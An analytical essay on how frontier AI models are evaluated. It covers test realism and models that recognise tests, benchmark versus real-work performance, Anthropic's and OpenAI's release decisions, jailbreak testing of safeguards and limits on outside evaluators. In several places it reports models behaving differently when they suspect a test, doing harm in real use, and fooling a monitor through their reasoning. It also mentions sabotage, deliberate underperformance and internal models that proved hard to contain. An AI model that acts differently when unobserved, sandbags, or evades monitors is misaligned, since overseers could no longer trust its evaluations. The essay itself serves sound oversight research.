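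Testers may not be able to keep making tests realistic enough to fool models, because they have to remove every reliable clue that a scenario is a test. If a scenario has 20 details and testers get each one right 95% of the time, it will contain at least one mistake 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). More capable models will probably notice subtler mistakes. Testers also can't be sure they have succeeded, because a model's statement that a scenario looks real may be wrong or dishonest. Confirming that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use requires data from after release, but the test was meant to predict that behavior before release.

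Ivanov replies that a test only has to be indistinguishable from real use, even if it doesn't convince the model that it is real. He accepts that models may then suspect tests in real use as well. If suspicion is equally common in both settings, it can't explain a difference in behavior between them. Ivanov reports that models could not distinguish his own alignment tests, LURE, from production data.

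The reply is right about measurement, but the incidents show that a model can do harm when it suspects a test during real use. That suspicion is acceptable only if the model stays careful when it is unsure. Anthropic's published principles for Claude advise it "to behave as if the consequences may be real". Developers can train models to do this and test whether they do, even if they cannot make every scenario convincing.

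Replaying real conversations avoids much of the race between making tests more realistic and models getting better at detecting them. But records of ordinary use contain few opportunities to sabotage a company or escape human control, so testers have the least real material to copy for the tests that most need to be realistic.

*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes keeping information about specific tests, training environments and oversight methods out of pretraining data. This could stop a model from recognising a benchmark it had read about, but the model might still notice that a situation was implausible. Cam acknowledges that the case for the proposal rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and experiments are under way.

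### Reading the reasoning, and testing for a difference

Written reasoning can reveal that a model suspects a test, but it can also mislead the reader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In another model's incident, the monitor worked only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Testers should therefore run monitors both with and without the reasoning.

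Training a model not to mention tests would make this evidence worse. Hobbhahn warns that attempts to reduce awareness could hide it rather than reduce it. Changing a model's internal activity is more promising. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers rarely have the access this requires, and a model that learned to recognise tests on its own might be harder to correct.

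Testers without that access can run several versions of each scenario that differ in how realistic they look and what their purpose seems to be, and publish the rate for each version. Hsu and Arnesen found that stating a purpose had a significant effect but stating "this is a test" did not, so adding that statement alone is not enough. If the rates differ as much as Fable 5.2's 34% and 7%, the developer should base its safety case on the higher rate until it knows which version better resembles real use.

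## Do capability scores predict performance in real work?

Once people use a model in their daily work, its developer can compare its test scores with how well it does that work. Much of the most detailed evidence so far comes from AI companies' research departments, where staff give tasks to coding agents and the company has records of the sessions.

### How often OpenAI's agents finish what researchers ask for

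OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measures success on these tasks. An AI classifier examines a session and judges whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed, and leaves tasks with an uncertain outcome out of the success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, although the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

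In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, with an updated method. The first two rows of the table give its results for tasks that agents finished without human help. The last two rows give rough time horizons, calculated by placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

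| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's tasks, it would have grown nearly fourfold. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but it is much less certain because estimating it requires extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Moving the two October rates by one point each, in opposite directions, gives an 80% horizon between 9 and 25 minutes.

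Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 36% to 47%. The rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, which would take a much larger shift, so the agents probably improved too.

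Counting only unaided successes makes agents look less useful than they are. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of tasks alone, then more than 70% of tasks succeeded in the end. OpenAI also announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the success rates because the intern works under human direction.

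### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He uses a model's score on Epoch AI's index to estimate its 80% horizon on METR's scale, which is the length of task it should finish 80% of the time. This estimate is 33 times the 80% horizon in the company's internal data for OpenAI, and 41 times for Google. Google's figure uses data it published on its own staff's tasks with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

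Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam's figure for OpenAI is plausible because 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes in the table.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are more informative than those of 133 and 177, because they compare each company's internal results with the benchmark predictions for its own models rather than with the frontier as a whole. If both pairs of ratios use the same internal horizons, they imply that benchmarks predict an 80% horizon of a little over six hours for both companies' models. Other evidence is roughly consistent with this. If GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours, a curve with a slope of 0.6 would put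 its 80% horizon at about eight hours.

The gap is smaller at 50% success, where 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. Marcus objected in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% success rate is a low bar and shows little about reliability. OpenAI's data support this, because success on its internal tasks falls slowly as tasks get longer but is far from certain even on short ones. Tasks of the same length probably vary more in difficulty in a real research department than in METR's suite.

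### What could explain a 33-fold gap

Part of the gap may arise because METR's human times are for people who have never seen the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If a task takes a newcomer five hours and an insider one, an agent that can just manage it has a horizon of five hours by METR's standard and one hour by the insider's. If OpenAI's estimates reflect an insider's speed and the difference is typically fivefold, the 33 shrinks to about 7.

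Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to his article. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in someone else's system, or for a speed-up that isn't possible on the hardware. If 20% of the tasks in each group were impossible, agents would have finished 57.5% of the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the remaining longer ones. The implied 80% horizon would then rise from 16 to 44 minutes.

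Success also means different things in the two sets of data. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may type one vague line, expecting to clarify it later. A single clarification can keep the task out of the 46%, even though the agent may have been able to do the work once the request was clear.

The tasks researchers delegate to agents are also a selected sample, which could bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers probably keep for themselves the jobs they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate. As they come to trust agents more, they may delegate harder jobs, which lowers it.

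Finally, the human times behind METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found. Multiplying this by the factors of 5 for familiarity and 2.7 for impossible tasks gives 31, which would explain nearly the whole gap. However, the factors for familiarity and impossible tasks rest on invented figures, and all three would have to be large and point in the same direction. More likely, they explain some of the gap, and agents really are less capable on messy work, as METR has found within its own tasks.

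Even the remaining gap overstates how much harder real work is. If tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than those that take 2 minutes, as Fithian found on METR's tasks, a model with a 12-minute horizon needs little improvement to reach 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 6.6 hours is then a 13-fold increase.

### Trials of developers with and without AI

An agent may save people time even if it fails half its tasks, and may slow them down even when it succeeds if they have to check and repair its work. The most direct way to measure its effect on their time is a randomised trial. METR published one in July 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and were randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20%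 faster.

The slowdown applies to models from early 2025, and in February 2026 METR reported that newer models appeared to speed developers up materially. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers evidently value the agents highly, although in interviews they also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Neither the survey nor the interviews measure how much the agents speed up research.

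METR no longer considers its original trial design reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk doing it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. With AI, five take 30 minutes and five still take two hours, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.5, a saving of 37.5%. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the study, the total for the remaining six falls only from 12 hours to 10.5, a measured saving of 12.5%.

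Developers had also begun running several agents at once. If three tasks that used to take two hours each now run side by side and all finish after three hours, the time per task has risen by 50%. But the developer finishes all three in three hours instead of six, which is twice as fast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

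Because the task is fixed, participants can't hold back the work that AI would help with most. Everyone gets an AI model, so people have less reason to refuse to take part. Counting active human time also avoids the problem of overlapping tasks. But the pilot only compares one model with another, not either model with working without AI. A script's running time is also unusually easy to measure, so the task resembles a benchmark more than most research does.

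A speed-up on one kind of task has a limited effect on a whole project. If such work takes up 30% of a researcher's time and becomes 1.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by only about 15% (1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / 1.8) = 1.15). OpenAI likewise says of its own figures that as agents take over some tasks, the ones they cannot do take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

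### Code that passes the tests but not the review

On a real project, code that passes automatic tests must still satisfy a maintainer, who may reject it because it is hard to read, breaks the project's conventions or creates extra work for others. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept 60% of the passing changes, so 48% of its attempts are usable. If its successor passes 90% but maintainers would accept only half of the passing changes, the usable share falls to 45% despite the higher benchmark score. Developers can train models on automatic tests much more cheaply than on maintainers' opinions, so scores could well rise in this way without a matching rise in useful work.

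Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, so a fair study would have them review both human and model changes without knowing who wrote each one, then compare the acceptance rates. If they accepted 60% of the model's passing changes and 75% of the human ones, the model's acceptance rate would be 80% of the human rate.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, which is how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. Companies would publish this along with how well they oversee their agents and how they divide up their computing power.

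According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff do the work in each category, and a separate Claude grader rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own).

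In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or level AL4, means that the model does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

The index covers research work in general, whereas OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate, so the 26% and the 46% are not comparable. A company whose researchers delegate only easy jobs could have a high success rate and a low index.

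However, Claude rates its own contribution. If it tends to overlook the planning and corrections that people do in meetings or in their heads, the index will be too high. Anthropic could check this by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The index also depends on how it weights tasks, which The Rundown AI reports it does by human working time. Suppose two kinds of work used to take 50 hours a week each, and Claude now leads one of them, so that people spend only five hours a week supervising it. Claude leads half of the original work, but if the weights are the hours that people work now, it leads only 5 of 55, or 9%. An index weighted this way could stay low even as AI took over most of the research.

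A high index also does not show that research has become faster, since Claude might lead a task but do it slowly or badly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of Google's AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that AI has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but it measured that progress with benchmarks.

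### Which way the scores err, and when that is cautious

Benchmarks mostly overstate how much useful work an agent can do alone, by an amount that depends on the measure. On OpenAI's internal tasks, time horizons are roughly 18 to 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, before allowing for differences in definition. The error is probably smallest for work with quick, clear feedback, such as watching a training run, and largest for code that has to fit into a complicated system and for decisions about what to research. OpenAI's researchers still delegate very little high-level planning to agents.

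Overestimating real-work performance is expensive for a customer deciding whether to buy a product, but it is usually the safer error for a developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and a model reaches that on benchmarks but manages only 2.2 hours in real work. If models' real-work horizons keep growing 2.6-fold every seven months, they will take about 21 months to reach 40 hours. The developer would therefore add the safeguards about 21 months early, which costs money and annoys some users. If benchmarks instead underestimated real-work performance by the same factor, models would pass the threshold about 21 months before the developer added safeguards.

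Developers would be wrong to correct for this by dividing their benchmark results by 33. The internal figures are averages over the tasks that researchers happen to need, but an attacker can choose tasks that a model does well and retry the ones it fails. The qualities that benchmarks ignore also matter less to attackers. Working code that a maintainer might reject as untidy can still break into a network. Hacking also gives quick feedback, which makes it more like a benchmark task than much of the work in OpenAI's data.

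Overestimating a model's capabilities is no longer cautious when a developer relies on the model for protection. Suppose a developer uses a model to review code for sabotage because it caught 90% of planted cases in a test. If it catches only 50% in real projects, five times as much sabotage gets through as the developer expects. Similarly, a developer that plans to have AI do much of its safety research will overestimate how quickly that research can go if it relies on a benchmark that exaggerates the model's ability.

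## From results to a release decision

Developers' rules usually describe what has to happen once a model reaches a capability threshold, but tests often don't show clearly whether it has. The developer can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or leave the question open and treat the model as if it had.

### Three ways to decide

In May 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its existing safeguards. This reasoning depends on Anthropic having judged the older model correctly, and Anthropic had been less confident in its conclusion about automated research for Mythos Preview than for any earlier model.

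In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, after the model found previously unknown flaws in software. Showing that a model has reached a threshold can take less evidence than showing that it has not, because a few clear successes are enough.

Anthropic took the third course with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, giving it stronger safeguards although its score in the weapons-planning trial was below the pass mark. It did something similar for research automation when it launched Opus 4.5, promising that every more capable model would get the sabotage risk report that its policy then required only for models able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic explains that it did not want compliance to rest on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The policy's only other requirement at that threshold was a level of security that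 the company already had, so it mattered less in practice whether Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold.

It makes sense to act as if a model has crossed a threshold when the expected harm that safeguards would prevent exceeds their cost. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $1 million in delays and lost customers, and releasing a model above the threshold without them would cause an expected $50 million of harm, all of which the safeguards would prevent. They are then worth adding whenever the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 2%. A developer that adds them only when that probability exceeds 50% is using a cut-off 25 times too high.

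### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in February 2026, teams of specialists wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised the report. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the release decision. For each dangerous capability, they considered the best score by any snapshot of the model.

By then, most of the tests for automated research were too easy for the model. On a task about making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. It needed an experimental scaffold to do this. The standard scaffold gave less than half that speed-up, which is below the mark. On a test of speeding up the training of a language model, it achieved a 34-fold speed-up, against a mark of 4.

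Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on staff impressions and its survey of 16 employees. By its final count, none of them expected the model to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's account that two respondents initially thought the model could already do this and three thought it probably could with three months of improvements. Some of the five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five and found that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection.

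When a company follows up only the answers that would trigger safeguards, the count of such answers can only fall, even if every clarification is sincere. Mowshowitz suspects that the respondents may have felt reminded of how important it was not to say yes. He also objects to the question, which asked whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, far above the 2% in the example, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

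The same employees' estimates of their productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. When people who use the same model every day differ this much, a survey of 16 can give only a rough idea of what the model can do. They agreed more about its weaknesses, which included difficulty managing a week of ambiguous work on its own and understanding which company priorities mattered most.

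METR (2026) made several of the same objections when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which also cited a staff survey. It considered the survey's sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research after its release. Anthropic could not have had that last piece of evidence when it decided whether to release the model.

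### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend line

Two months later, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under a new version of its policy, which set the threshold for automated research at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company used its capability index to check whether progress had sped up. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card's risk evaluations, the slope of the index had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend.

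Nearly all of that range is above 2. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to specific advances that human researchers had made with little help from AI. An index can't confirm or refute this, since it shows how fast models improved but not why. To check the explanation, an outsider would need to know which advances Anthropic meant and how its staff had made them.

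Later data gave the explanation some support. Before Mythos Preview, the trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above that trend, which put it less than a month ahead of it. If AI had already doubled the speed of research, the next models would probably have scored further above the trend. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model at the time, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

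Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. The company released the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Neither the survey nor the trend line determined this restriction, and the company notes that its scaling policy did not require it.

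### The objection that companies judge themselves

Mowshowitz's main complaint about Opus 4.6 is that the model passed one test after another, and management then went ahead on the basis of surveys and impressions. Anthropic had described some tests as able to rule a threshold in, but a model could pass those and still end up below the threshold. He quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks this goes against the spirit of the original policy and that the original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. Mowshowitz thinks releasing Opus 4.6 was the right decision, but he worries that the same process will not reliably give the right answer for a more dangerous model.

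Anthropic replies, in part, that it has no better option. Models now do very well on any task precise enough for a formal test, which leaves long, ambiguous work that a program cannot score. The company points out that it already relies on expert judgement for other risks, such as biological weapons. When it launched Opus 4.6, it also admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its thresholds.

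This is a good reason to use judgement, but it does not explain why the company's own managers and staff should be the judges. They have a financial interest in the answer, and they choose how to describe it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought a higher factor was plausible but the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions of the report are literally true on this point, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined a factor of 1.5.

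A company could easily fix part of the problem by deciding before a survey how many positive answers would trigger safeguards, asking for probabilities instead of yes or no, and letting an outside group collect the answers. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. These changes would remove several opportunities to steer the result, though they wouldn't make staff well calibrated.

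### How hard the safeguards are to defeat

Once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, its case for release depends on its safeguards. Anthropic considered its safeguards sufficient, and so judged that Mythos Preview posed a very low but not negligible risk of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons. Testers then have to measure the safeguards as carefully as they measured the model's capabilities.

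Evaluators usually measure safeguards by how long skilled testers take to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards across most forbidden requests in a category. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This measure is more useful than the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, because a fixed list of prompts doesn't test the safeguards against attackers who adapt when an attempt fails.

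Seven hours of expert work is a much smaller obstacle for a crowd than for one person. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes seven hours on average and the chance of success is the same in every hour. Someone who tries for one hour has a 13% chance of finding one. If 20 people of equal skill each try for an hour, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%, and that person can share the method with everyone else. Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers, so the estimate overstates the risk from a lone novice, but a novice can copy a published jailbreak without any skill.

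When testers find nothing, the hours they spent give only a lower limit on the average time needed to succeed. By the 3/N rule for rare failures, ten hours without a success are compatible with an average of little more than three hours, and 3,000 hours with an average of 1,000. In early 2025, Anthropic announced that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of its filters without finding a universal jailbreak. It then opened a revised version to the public for about a week as an eight-level challenge, and four people passed every level.

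The figure also applies only to the version that testers attacked. A developer can strengthen a filter after someone finds a jailbreak, or weaken it because customers complain about refusals. If a model's weights are public, even a high number of hours is no reassurance, because anyone can run the model without the filters.

### What outside testers get

Outside testing could answer the objection that developers judge their own models, but its value depends on what the testers can see, how long they have, who pays them and what they may publish.

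External testers often have very little time. AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz considers enough only for limited automated tests. The evaluation group Apollo Research did not formally assess the same model, because Opus 4.6 so often stated that it was being tested and Apollo did not have time to work out what this meant for the results. A system card that only names such groups as testers can make the testing seem much more thorough than it was.

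Outside reviewers' access ranges from a finished document to internal records. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and found its evidence generally clear. In its updated review of the February risk report, METR noted that the published argument relied substantially on private tests and monitoring, but METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the conclusions did not change, but a veto can affect what reviewers write even if nobody uses it.

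In October, Anthropic began giving METR's staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to examine the material and publish reasoned conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but companies supply the computing credits it uses, and it can do such an investigation only if a company grants it access.

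*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Other companies could then copy what works, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is impossible if both publish only a verdict. Cotra concedes that companies will insist on some redactions, and a report METR published six weeks later showed how extensive these can be.

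### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, staff numbers and the company's forecasts for a future model. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual data requests.

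Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team based this range on judgement rather than a formula.

Outsiders can examine one part of this, the trend in Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With models from every developer included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as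 Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

With public models alone, a single jump at Mythos Preview explains the data fairly well, and progress may have continued at its old speed before and after. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that the unreleased internal models lie along a steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so that models the company never released could go on the same timeline.

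METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that AI adds 0.8 times the old rate, and progress without it would be 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate.

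The interviews show why a cause is hard to establish. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. Even if it were accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

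Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It published a table of the subjects it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but because those details were redacted, readers have to take one of its most important findings almost entirely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

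The reason is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up progress would be dangerous if faster progress is dangerous. But a company could also use it to justify withholding the evidence that regulators would most want. As a compromise, a second group chosen by a government could read the redacted material and state publicly whether it agrees with METR.

METR disclosed other limits. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

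The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which is a doubling. The central figure is about 2, and the range runs from 1.3 to 3. With this result, a company would have to respond if its policy was to act whenever it couldn't rule out a crossing, but not if it acted only on a clear one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that the public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic determined in November that it had met the threshold.

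### What laws and official schemes require

Official schemes mostly require developers to test and to disclose something about the tests, but they specify much less about how good the measurements must be.

The US government finalised a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 but has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell what tests it calls for, how long testers get or whether anyone will see the results. Companies including Anthropic have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge alone does not settle how much those evaluators may see or publish.

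The US government has also reportedly asked that its own testers examine new models before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does. If the launch date is fixed, going second leaves AISI less time. For example, if there were ten working days between first access and launch and the US testers took seven, AISI would have three, which is what it had for Opus 4.6. If both tested at the same time, each could have all ten days and check the other's findings.

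California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model has reached a threshold for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. But it does not require outside testing, a minimum number of trials or a margin of error, so a developer could comply by running a weak test and describing it accurately.

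The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets the most demanding requirements for the measurement itself. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Their tests should be scientifically rigorous, which includes being valid and reproducible, and testers should try to elicit as much from the model as a realistic attacker could. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

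These requirements address the right problems but don't set a standard for meeting them. Nobody has agreed on how many attempts or hours of attack are enough, or which scaffold is adequate, so the AI Office has to judge each report. A developer could also meet every requirement and still have no evidence that its results predict what happens after release.

### Models that stay inside the company

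A check tied to release comes too late if the company's staff are already using the model. Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, the company's first review of this kind. The system card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. A company may not publish a system card at all for a model it never releases.

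On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether future frontier models should remain internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

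Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not stop the model from tampering with the company's systems or the training of its own successor. Staff may also give the model more access than any customer could. Measuring that risk requires testing the company's internal permissions and monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did this in a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

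Some rules cover internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, though the public does not see these summaries. OpenAI's Critical level calls for safeguards during development. The European duties, however, apply mainly to models that a company places on the market. A rule that applied to each model from the day most employees gained access to it, the date METR used for its timeline, would close much of the gap.

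### Questions to ask of a published safety report

- Did the scores come from the version people will use, and if not, why should they carry over?
- What result would have led the developer to add safeguards or delay, and did it decide this before seeing the scores?
- If it ruled a danger out, how hard did testers try to get the model's best performance, and how high could the true figure still be?
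- If staff or experts made the judgement, how many were there, what exactly did the developer ask them, and did anyone change an answer?
- Did anyone look for cheating, deliberate underperformance and signs that the model recognised the test?
- How many hours did skilled people spend attacking the final safeguards, and what did they find?
- Which outsiders tested the model, for how long, and what could the company stop them from publishing?
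- When did employees start using the model, and which tests had it passed by then?
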